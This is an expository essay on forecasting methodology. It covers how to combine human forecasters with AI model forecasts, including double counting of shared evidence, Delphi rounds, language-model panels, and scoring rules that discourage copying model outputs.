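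Suppose a model forecasts 200 applications to each of two grant programmes, and that this is the best estimate from public data. A forecaster reads the same data less well and estimates 160 for each. She also knows that a university is about to send 80 extra applications to the second programme, so she raises her second estimate to 240. If she averages her estimates with the model's, she answers 180 and 220. She should have copied the model's 200 for the first programme and added her 80 applications to its forecast for the second, giving 280. By giving the model the same weight both times, she followed it too closely on the programme she had extra information about and not closely enough on the other.

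In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told people which inputs the algorithm used. This reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, and error fell by 34%.

The organiser can also build this into the question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a forecast with asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for what only they know. In the example, the answer to the second question is "80 more". The paper proves that asking for the adjustment is more accurate if people make random errors when they interpret public data, because the adjustment leaves those errors out. The advantage shrinks if people also make random errors when they judge their private information, and it disappears if they make no random errors at all. Experiments with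 students and online workers supported these predictions.

For an organiser who already has a model forecast, such an adjustment comes close to measuring independent information directly. But people must know what the model has already taken into account. The experiments clearly separated public from private data. With a language model that has read much of the internet and can search for more, a forecaster may report a newspaper article as private information when the model has read it too.

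In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information about the patient, or both. The additional information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, although both came partly from the same material.

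Here is an example of the second error, using odds. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and a public report triples the odds of the event. A forecaster and a model have both read the report, and each also has separate evidence that doubles the odds, so each arrives at 6 to 1 (86%). Combining their evidence correctly means counting the report once, which gives 3 × 2 × 2, or 12 to 1 (92%). A forecaster who treats the two views as independent multiplies 6 by 6 and gets 36 to 1 (97%). If fifty people do this with the same model, they all count the report twice, and averaging their answers doesn't correct the error.

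Giving the model less weight would partly offset the double counting in this example, but no fixed reduction suits every question, because the amount of shared evidence varies. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. A forecasting organiser can also have people forecast the same question separately from the model, then combine the forecasts with a formula.

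### Before or after one's own answer

Da and Huang's work on Estimize supports collecting a blind forecast before showing people each other's numbers. The evidence on when to show AI advice is less direct. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made a prediction first, and the system used it to decide whether to offer advice. It tended to offer advice when the algorithm was more accurate than the person's first answer and to withhold advice that would have misled them. With this help, people became about as accurate as the algorithm, a significant improvement over earlier methods. They also responded more to advice when they received it only some of the time.

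That experiment shows the value of selective advice, which requires a first answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. Selective advice is also harder to give in forecasting, because the system has to predict which questions the model will forecast better than people. The SAGE team tried to predict this near the end of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Given one question on which the model beat the human aggregate and one on which it didn't, the team's best method would have told them apart about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

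Advice may also influence people less while they gather information than when they form a judgment. Abeliuk and colleagues cite an experiment that found this by offering advice at different stages of a task. If this also holds for AI, someone who sees the model's forecast first may still look for evidence but then give that evidence too little weight. A blind forecast, made before seeing the model's, would preserve what the evidence contributed to their judgment.

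The weight was 0.14 in 2018, when the model's forecast was on the screen from the start, and about 0.4 to 0.65 in the 2026 experiment, where people answered first. The studies differ in too many other ways to show what effect the order had. An organiser could test the effect of order by randomly choosing who sees the model's forecast before answering and who sees it afterwards, then comparing the final aggregates of equally large groups.

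The case for taking the blind forecast first doesn't depend on that result, because a blind forecast lets the organiser choose the model's weight later. The main drawback is the extra time it takes forecasters, particularly if people now do much of their research with AI, because they would have to research the question once without it and again with it.

### What kind of help to give

A model can help forecasters without giving them a number, or it can give them a number along with its sources and reasons. These choices affect how much of the model's error the forecasters share.

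The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested showing forecasters the model's number alone more thoroughly than any other format. The number helped skilled forecasters somewhat and others very little. It is easy to record and to remove from the calculation afterwards, but people can't tell from it whether it already reflects their own evidence. To judge that, they need to know what the forecast is based on, and the demand experiments suggest that even a list of the model's inputs is useful. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a list of the sources it consulted and the date of its last search. It is conjecture that this would help people as much as a short list of inputs to a simple algorithm.

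Forecasters who read a model's arguments can learn of facts they had missed, but if they all read the same argument, they may all make the same mistake. Schoenegger and colleagues' assistants could give forecasts, reasons and feedback in a single conversation, so, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out, the study does not isolate what produced the gain. The biased assistant also helped individuals, which suggests that something besides accurate numbers contributed, perhaps just keeping people from wild guesses.

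Showing people an AI's evidence without its forecast would let them form their own probability. The radiology experiment gives this some support, since additional information about patients helped while AI predictions did not. But that information came from medical records rather than from an AI's search. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people who saw only historical charts did slightly worse on average than the control group, which saw none, although the two groups also used different platforms. People would also still have information in common if the AI selected the same ten articles for everyone.

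A critic could read a forecaster's draft and look for missing evidence or faulty reasoning, but this may backfire. In Ming's results, the nine people who used the model to check an earlier guess had by far the worst scores, worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. They apparently used it to confirm their reasoning rather than challenge it. A critic instructed to argue against the draft might do better, but Ming did not test one.

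The closest thing Ming tested was a "Socratic" model, which refused to give answers and asked questions instead. Nine of the 30 people who used it reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with nine of 42 in the main experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied the model's answer did about as well as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with it at about 1 or 2 out of 10. If forecasters can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, few are likely to keep using one they dislike this much.

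Most people can already converse freely with a model. This lets them ask about gaps in their own knowledge, which may be why Ming's best forecasters did so well with it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found no gain from averaging the best human's and the best model's rankings of new ventures, but it leaves open the possibility that people could gain more by working with a model interactively. Because conversations differ, people may also share less of the model's error than if they all saw the same number. But nobody can subtract a conversation's effect from a forecast, and the organiser may not know which probabilities the model mentioned.

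The organiser could instead give different people different help. So far, the evidence for this comes from groups of models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested groups of three language models that forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own. In some groups, every model had the same information, and in others, each model had only part of it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that dividing the evidence among AI agents avoids herding and leads to more substantive revisions than giving them all the same material. People might respond the same way, but they can also search for what they were not given.

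A simpler version is to show different people forecasts from different models. In the invented crowd with independent human errors, the aggregate had an error variance of 0.161 when people gave a single model a weight of 0.8. Splitting the fifty people among three equally accurate models lowers the variance to 0.136 if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, as in Spiro's data, and to 0.107 if the correlation is 0.5. Both figures are still far above the 0.020 of the blind forecasts, because the fifty people are relying on only three models, which learned from much the same text.

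## Running several rounds: Delphi and its variants

In the Delphi method, a group answers the same questions in several rounds. Members answer separately and anonymously, then see a summary of everyone's answers before the next round. An organiser who collects blind forecasts and later revised ones is already running a two-round version. The organiser still has to choose what to show people between rounds, how many rounds to hold, and where to bring in an AI model.

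### The procedure and its record

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a method they had devised at RAND, an American research organisation, to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. A typical exercise has four steps:

1. Each member answers alone, usually on a questionnaire.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary without names. It usually gives the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
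3. Members answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explains, people whose answers lie outside the quartiles must defend or reconsider them.
4. After the last round, the organiser takes the median or another statistic as the group's answer, whether or not the members agree.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, and the statistical summary removes the need to agree on a single answer.

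Most comparisons favour Delphi over simpler ways of using a group. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi beat plain statistical combinations of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat groups that talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. A 12 to 2 record is unlikely to be chance, but 5 to 1 could easily be. Neither count shows how large the gains were, and they may be small. *Improving deliberation*, by Collins, summarises an experiment by Sniezek in which Delphi reduced error by 2.3% compared with averaging individual estimates, and discussion to a consensus reduced it by 0.8%.

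*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND's own tests, in which students answered almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. These counts don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which some groups used Delphi to forecast 16 economic indices and others used any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two.

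### Why a second round helps or fails

Dalkey found that the further people started from the displayed median, the further they moved towards it. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. This second tendency was much weaker, but it is why Delphi works. People who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than people who changed them, so the average moved towards the answers of the better informed, as in Becker's decentralised networks.

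Moving towards the median adds no information by itself. If everyone moves exactly to the displayed median, the group agrees but its median doesn't change. This movement can also do harm, because someone with unusual evidence is likely to start far from the median and so to move furthest.

Suppose five people forecast how many of a region's 100 hospitals will run short of a drug. Two of them, D and E, have spoken to the supplier. The organiser shows everyone the median, 40. In the end, 60 hospitals run short. The table gives the first answers and three possible second rounds.

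| | First answers | Everyone moves halfway to the median | D and E stay, others move halfway to the median | D and E explain, others move halfway to D's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Median | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Mean | 44 | 42 | 47 | 53 |
| Average individual error | 20 | 18 | 17 | 11 |

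When everyone drifts toward the median, their answers get closer together and, on average, individually more accurate. But the mean gets worse, and the highest answer falls to 55, so the range no longer includes 60. When D and E keep their original answers, the mean improves but the median doesn't, because nobody's answer has crossed it. The median improves only when the others learn why D and E answered high. But the group then depends on the supplier being right. If only 30 hospitals had run short, the explanation would have doubled the median's error from 10 to 20.

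### Numbers, reasons and conversation

The main variants differ in what people see before they answer again, and when.

| Variant | What people see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Median and quartiles | After everyone has answered |
| Reasons only | Written reasons without the forecasts | After everyone has answered |
| Numbers with reasons | Both | After everyone has answered |
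| Real-time Delphi | The current summary, often with reasons | Whenever they visit the site |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | Whatever comes up in conversation | After everyone has answered alone |
| IDEA protocol | Each member's estimate and range, then a guided discussion | After everyone has answered alone |

In tests, sharing reasons has helped less than one would expect, given that only reasons, not numbers, could have told A, B and C about the supplier. Dalkey compared a group that saw medians and quartiles with one that also saw the reasons of people whose answers lay outside the quartiles, and found that the reasons did not make the group more accurate. In another RAND experiment that circulated reasons, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined. But these were small groups of students guessing at almanac facts, and few of them probably had much to explain.

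In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people to forecast real events by answering ten yes-or-no questions, showed each person between 6 and 18 earlier answers with reasons, and let them revise. Two thirds of the answers shown always contradicted the person's own, whether or not that person was right, so the majority was no guide to the truth and only the reasons could help. People changed at most just over one answer in ten, and changes for the worse roughly cancelled out changes for the better. These figures count only switches between yes and no, not smaller changes in confidence.

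Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, had recommended asking panellists for detailed reasoning and feeding it back to the panel, as the best clue to the correct answer. The later experiment doesn't refute this, because its reasons came from 30 members of the public who probably knew little that the readers didn't. Reasons help most when someone on the panel knows a fact that the others don't, or when people have understood the question differently. An organiser can often tell from the first-round answers whether either is true.

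Real-time Delphi replaces separate rounds with a site where people can see the current summary and revise their forecasts whenever they like. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) imagined giving each expert a console linked to a computer that would work out the group's response and send it back. The appeal is speed. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a figure of three to four months for a typical three-round conventional study. But if people see the summary before they answer, the process becomes an open sequence, and early answers can hide later forecasters' evidence. Asking each person for a blind forecast first removes most of that problem, though early and late visitors will still see different summaries.

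### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. People first investigate the questions and give private estimates with ranges. They then see the anonymous estimates of others in their group and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clarify the question's meaning and test the evidence, and the group doesn't have to agree. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these second estimates mathematically. According to *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, this helps to control groupthink.

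In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The 76 participants worked in eight groups and discussed their answers by email for ten days. Fifty-eight of them took part in the second round, and the researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions.

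Individuals gained more than groups did. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, and the typical person improved two thirds of the estimates they changed. The typical group improved only 52% of its changed estimates. Six of the eight groups became more accurate overall, though only slightly. Their ranges, which should have contained 80% of the results, contained 69% in the first round and 77% in the second. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions.

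The largest corrections usually came from clearing up ambiguous wording. The data agencies had checked the questions beforehand, but two were still ambiguous. The discussion also caught simple slips. One participant had put the starfish density at 60 and corrected it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. An organiser can get part of this benefit without showing anyone a forecast, by reading the first-round reasons for signs of misunderstanding and sending everyone a clearer question.

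### Panels of language models

A panel of language models can finish several rounds in minutes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaced expert commentary on the future of generative AI with text from language models.

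Giving one model many roles produces less variety than readers might expect from the job titles. Lorenz and Fritz gave models five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and asked them about the risk of AI-assisted ransomware. In the first round, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. Another model then summarised the answers and arguments for the panel. After the panel revised its answers, the difference between roles had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Close agreement among roles played by one model can therefore be misleading, because a panel run on another model can agree just as closely on a different answer.

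The paper's strongest evidence of accuracy comes from panels that answered only once, so feedback between rounds cannot explain it. Panels of two leading models estimated how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and their estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual success rates. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared the models with human experts on quantities that nobody can observe directly. That comparison measures agreement between panels, not accuracy, and two human panels in one of the studies differed by 16.6 points on average.

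A panel can agree because its members misread ambiguous wording in the same way. One ransomware question was about the size of a ransom when the victim pays, but the briefing also gave the share of victims who pay. On each of two models, four of the five panellists multiplied the ransom size by that share and started from the result, which was far too low. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, and a clearer question brought the estimates much closer to the human experts'.

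Two other experiments tested whether models forecast more accurately after an exchange. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, three different models with the same information read each other's forecasts and reasons, which reduced the log loss of their median forecast by about 4%. Log loss penalises giving a low probability to what happens. When each model had different information, the gain was about the same size but could have been chance. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though this too could have been chance. The researchers made four such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so even the 4% gain is tentative.

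Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answer alone, discuss in groups of three until they agreed, and then answer alone again. A model's typical error in estimating the number of discs in photographs of a jar fell from a factor of about 3.0 on its first answer to about 2.5 on its last. Discussion also helped more than seeing only the other models' numbers. This supports exchanging reasons more clearly than Dalkey's results with students did. Copies of the same model again gained nothing from discussion with each other.

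The researchers then had the models forecast 44 events in the 2026 football World Cup, without a final round of separate answers. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the 12 separate forecasts on 31 of the events. Its accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket's prices, although the models couldn't search for news.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that discussion added information, but simpler explanations exist. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on both the jars and the football, so the groups may have improved just by giving their best member more influence. Bolder forecasts would also have helped, since the market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events. The case for mixing models is that the best one is hard to pick in advance. When the same three models judged conference submissions,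 Anthropic's was the most accurate and Google's the least.

### Using AI between rounds of a human panel

If a model's forecast is counted among a human panel's answers, it affects the median that everyone sees. It is better to calculate that median from people's answers only and keep the model's forecast in a separate column.

A model can also summarise the panel's reasons, but a small panel may not need this. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging written reasons overloaded or discouraged people in groups of up to 19. A panel of a hundred does need some kind of summary, and anything the model leaves out or distorts will affect everyone at once. Participants should be able to read the original comments and correct the summary of their own comments.

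There is little evidence on whether such summaries improve forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, a model condensed Metaculus users' comments into three short pieces of information, which did not significantly improve other models' first forecasts. The test was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Among the mixed groups, the estimated gain from all three pieces was nearly twice the gain from deliberation, but its standard error was as large as the estimate.

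When nobody on the panel disagrees, a model can supply counter-arguments. But Bolger and colleagues found that people who changed their minds after reading contrary reasons were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. A fluent argument from a model against the majority could have the same effect, so it is probably safer to ask the model for specific facts on both sides, with sources that people can check.

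A model forecast is best revealed in its own round, after people have exchanged reasons and revised their forecasts. If the organiser shows a human median of 30% and a model forecast of 50% together, someone who moves from 25% to 35% could be responding to either. With separate rounds, the organiser can see how far people moved after seeing each one.

### Planning the rounds

In the first round, people should give a blind forecast with their main reasons and sources. The organiser should then clarify the question if necessary and circulate the reasons before any numbers. This order is a judgment based on how Delphi works, not on a direct test. People can move towards a displayed median without having learned anything, but they will respond to a reason only if it persuades them. As a compromise, Dalkey proposed telling each person only where they stand in the group, for example that 90% of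 the answers were lower. This warns people that their answer is unusual without giving them a number to move towards.

Two rounds are usually enough. Accuracy peaked in the second round of Dalkey's experiment, and further rounds take more of participants' time. Hemming and colleagues lost 18 of their 76 participants after the first round. A third round makes sense when there is something new to show participants, such as a model forecast or important news. Tournaments on long-term risks may need more rounds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a later section describes, had four stages.

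Some questions may not need a second round. Dalkey found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, revision tended to make it worse. The organiser can't know in advance how accurate an answer will be, but Dalkey also found that a group's average rating of its own competence on a question helped predict this. Such ratings are less useful for choosing participants, since Hemming and colleagues found almost no relation between how highly participants rated their expertise in a subject and how accurate they were on it.

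When a group converges without new evidence, its answers move closer together but its error hardly changes, as in the Zurich experiment. Dalkey's data fit this pattern, since the group's error was larger relative to the spread in the second round than in the first. The first-round spread is therefore the better guide to uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz reach the same conclusion for panels of language models, and also recommend looking at the disagreement between different underlying models.

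The organiser can check for drift by dividing each person's move by their initial distance from the median. In the hospital example, when A, B, D and E were drifting, they all moved exactly half the distance, whatever they knew. When D and E relied on their evidence, they didn't move, while A and B still moved half the distance. Unequal shares don't prove that the people who stayed put knew more, because they may just have been stubborn. Answers that land exactly on a displayed number are another warning sign. Dalkey found that surprisingly many people moved straight to the nearest quartile.

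The best check is to ask everyone who changes a forecast which fact or argument changed their mind. If twelve people move from 20% to 40% and none of them can name one, the group has probably converged without gaining information. If all twelve name the same article, the group has gained one piece of evidence, which the organiser should count only once.

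## Scoring rules, copying and disclosure of AI use

A blind forecast is only useful if people make it without looking at a model, and the scoring can give them a reason to look. Most tournaments use a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This encourages honesty, but a probability copied from a model in a minute scores as well as the same probability reached after a week of research.

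### Why an honest forecaster copies

Metaculus explains properness with the chance that a die will show a six. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The honest answer of 17% then scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters can raise their average score by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability, the honest answer scores higher, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for 5%. The Brier score is also proper.

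Suppose a model with an excellent record gives an event a 20% chance, and a forecaster has no information that the model lacks. He then believes the chance is about 20%, so under any proper scoring rule he gets his best expected score by submitting the model's number.

Research improves his score only a little. Suppose a week of work would show that the right probability is 30%. His expected Brier score would be 0.21 if he answered 30%, 0.22 if he copied the 20%, and 0.25 if he answered 50%. Copying would therefore get him three quarters of the improvement over 50% that the week of work would.

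Metaculus initially hides its community forecast, partly to prevent this kind of copying. In 2023 its staff also mentioned a possible leaderboard that would count only each person's last forecast before the community forecast was revealed. Both measures work when the site can hide the forecast being copied, but it can't hide a public chatbot's answer.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

Metaculus now ranks tournament entrants by their Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a person's logarithmic score and everyone else's. The scores on each question add up to zero, so nobody gains if everybody copies the same model. But a person who copies it while competing against less accurate people does very well. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, for example, a person who had submitted the best bot's forecasts would have outscored one of the ten professionals.

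Each person's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score. Squaring makes gambling more attractive, because a certain total of 20 counts as 400, while an even chance of 10 or 30 counts as 500 on average. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions, which is reasonable because skill adds up faster than luck over many questions. The incentive to gamble is stronger in a short tournament.

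An older Metaculus score compared each person with the median of the other forecasts, so copying that median scored zero. The median is hard to beat, and Metaculus began replacing the score after many users found it demoralising. Copying could still win money under the older score, because prizes depended on the exponential of a person's total, multiplied by the share of time they had a forecast standing. A copier's total of zero became 1, more than anyone with a negative total could get. This probably explains how the copying bot in Metaculus' 2022 analysis could have won a tournament. An organiser who wants copying to earn nothing has to check the prize formula as well as the scoring formula.

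### Paying for improvement on the model forecast

The simplest remedy is to pay each person their logarithmic score minus the model's. Someone who submits the model's forecast gets zero. The rule is still proper, because no forecaster can change the model's score. But if fifty people read the same report and all move from 20% to 30%, the organiser pays fifty times for one piece of evidence.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a rule that pays for it once. There is one standing forecast, which anyone can change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With logarithmic scores, moving the forecast from r to p earns

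ln(p/r) if the event happens, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it does not.

Suppose the organiser starts with a model forecast of 20% and a forecaster moves it to 30%. She gains ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 if the event happens and loses 0.134 if it does not. If 30% is right, her expected gain is 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 = 0.028. If the model's 20% is right, her expected loss is 0.026. The table continues the example with three more people.

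| | Standing forecast afterwards | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser enters the model forecast | 20% | – | – |
| Ana raises it | 30% | 0.405 | −0.134 |
| Ben agrees and leaves it alone | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Carla lowers it | 25% | −0.182 | 0.069 |
| David raises it | 50% | 0.693 | −0.405 |
| Organiser's total payment | | 0.916 | −0.470 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the payment for a single move from 20% to 50%. As Hanson shows, the organiser's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part. Starting from the organiser's best estimate is also cheapest. If the organiser believes the model's 20% and starts there, the expected payment is at most 0.50, even if the forecasters end up certain of the outcome. Starting from 50% could cost 0.69, because the organiser would also pay for information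 the model had already provided.

The organiser has to convert these units into money. At $100 per unit, Ana's correct move has an expected value of $2.80, which won't pay for much research. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post, treats the multiplier as the price the organiser pays for information and suggests setting it by the importance of the question. Paying an expected $50 for a move like Ana's would require about $1,800 per unit. Because of luck, someone who made fifty such moves on independent questions, and correctly put the probability at 30% each time, would still lose money overall about one time in five.

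Forecasters must therefore bear losses as well as receive gains. If the organiser pays out gains but doesn't deduct losses, a person who fully agrees with the model's 20% can still expect to gain 0.081 by moving it to 30%. The organiser can remove most of this incentive by giving everyone a starting balance and deducting losses from it, as long as the balance doesn't run out.

The market rule fits poorly with the rounds in the previous section. People have to see the standing forecast, so the organiser must collect blind forecasts before the market opens. Only the first person to act on a fact gets paid for it, so forecasters have good reason to withhold their evidence until they have changed the forecast. Subtracting the model's score from each person's score avoids both problems, but the organiser then pays several people for the same fact.

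Under either rule, copying earns nothing only if people copy the model the organiser used. If the starting forecast comes from one company's model, someone may profit by submitting the average of that forecast and one from a rival's model. Like the stale market price in Dominus' analysis, a model forecast from ten days ago also lets people earn money, because they can ask the model again today. The organiser should combine forecasts from several leading models, correct the result for known faults such as staying too close to 50%, and refresh it on a published schedule.

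### Paying for a better aggregate

An organiser can also calculate the aggregate with and without a person's forecast and pay that person for the difference in score. The aggregate without their forecast doesn't depend on their answer, so this gives them the same incentive as paying them for the accuracy of the whole aggregate. Peker (2022) tested that incentive in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*.

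In Peker's experiments, people predicted how many heads a biased coin would show in 100 flips. Everyone saw the same ten sample flips, and "experts" saw another ten of their own. Suppose six of the shared flips and seven of an expert's private flips are heads, so the expert's best estimate is 65. If the other four members of the group saw only the shared flips and answer 60, the expert has to answer 85 to bring the group's average to 65.

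In the first experiment, with 321 participants, computer programs played the other group members and always repeated the shared evidence, much as people who copy one model would. Experts paid for the group's accuracy moved their answers further towards their private evidence than experts paid for their own accuracy. The average difference was 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. Most of the adjustments were too small. In the second experiment, the other members were people, and the average shift was 3.4 points in groups of ten.

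So people can respond to this incentive, but Peker's experts knew exactly what the others had seen, and each group had only one expert. Forecasters in a tournament don't know how many others have consulted a model, and several may overcorrect at once. They also no longer report what they believe. It seems safer to ask for honest forecasts and correct for shared information when combining them, as the next section describes.

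### Winner-takes-all contests

In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) analyse a contest in which only the closest forecast of a quantity wins. Contestants share some evidence, and each also has some private evidence. They exaggerate their private evidence to stand out, and in the model this makes the crowd's average more accurate than an average of honest forecasts.

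This benefit may require a large crowd, because ties are rare in small groups and contestants have less reason to stand out. In a contest among ten experts in Peker's second experiment, answers shifted by an average of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The contestants departed from their best estimates more often than people paid for their own accuracy did, but they moved towards the shared evidence almost as often as away from it.

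When forecasts are probabilities, a contest can reward people for differing from the model even if they have no additional information. Suppose ten people compete on a single question and all believe a model's forecast of 20%. If they all copy it, each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them answers 19% instead, she wins the whole prize whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time. Her different answer gives the organiser no new information about the event.

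*WOMAC* (2025) identifies luck as the main fault of such contests, since noisy outcomes often let weaker forecasters win. It proposes scoring each person against the best combination of the other contestants' forecasts, chosen after the outcomes are known. That should make the ranking more stable. But if most contestants rely on the same model, the best combination of their forecasts will probably reflect that model's forecasts, and anyone who copies the model will score well.

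### Questions that will not resolve in time

None of these payments works for a question about 2100, because the forecasters would have to wait for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into separate groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) argues for using the method on long-range risks.

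Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters might settle on an answer that takes less work. They imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero with no effort, 100 million after "a quick Google search", or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing only their own answer. The paper rules out the first two outcomes by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the full work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

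Today people would do the quick search by asking a chatbot. Everyone can get its answer in seconds and knows that the others can too, so the model's forecast is an obvious number to agree on, even for people who think it is wrong.

The paper's formal model can show how strong this effect might be. In that model, people want to be close to the truth and, because of the prize, close to the average forecast. Each has only a private estimate, which is also their best guess of what the others will say, so they report it honestly. Now add a public model forecast. Let λ be the weight a person would honestly give to their own evidence, with the rest going to the model, and let r be the share of their motivation that comes from the prize. If everyone else gives their own evidence a weight of k, their average will probably lie between the model's forecast and the truth, so a person who wants to match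 it has to stay closer to the model as well. Solving for the k at which nobody wants to change gives

k = (1 − r)λ/(1 − rλ).

In a simplified model, suppose people would give their own evidence half the weight if they reported honestly. They give it a third of the weight when the prize makes up half of their motivation, 9% when it makes up nine tenths, and none when only the prize matters. Neither of the paper's two studies tested this, since both took place before people had capable chatbots.

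Karger and colleagues discuss private evidence. Someone who has read an untranslated article may leave it out of her forecast if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. They propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to 61%, and evidence that rare is what an organiser most wants from people who already have an AI model.

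The first study had 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, a few weeks ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third a lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median errors for participants' middle estimates were −0.53 with prizes for accuracy, −0.52 with prizes for matching the panel and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which scored the whole range each person gave, the accuracy group did significantly better than the matching group.

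This supports paying people to predict the forecasts of better forecasters, but it provides less evidence about two similar groups predicting each other's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants had a stronger reason to be truthful when predicting a panel of experts than they would have had when predicting a group no better than themselves.

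The second study did use two similar teams, with 22 top forecasters between them. In August 2020 they estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Karger and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence for the method, but they were paying for agreement, and both teams could read the same published epidemiological models. The forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but there had already been 317,000 by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

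For questions that resolve far in the future, it may be better to pay for evidence than for agreement. Metaculus (2025) ran a student contest with RAND in which $3,000 of the $10,000 in prizes went to comments, judged on qualities such as clarity and substance. Judges in a similar contest could compare each comment with the model's answer and reward facts it had missed.

### What platforms allow and what they can detect

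The general competition rules of Metaculus (2025) let people use AI tools as long as their submissions reflect "their own decisions and understanding". Bots can't win prizes unless a contest specifically allows them. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) set the same conditions for a contest with $30,000 in prizes. A forecaster who reads a model's reasoning, agrees with it and submits its number seems to comply, so these rules don't prevent copying or give the organiser a measure of how much occurred.

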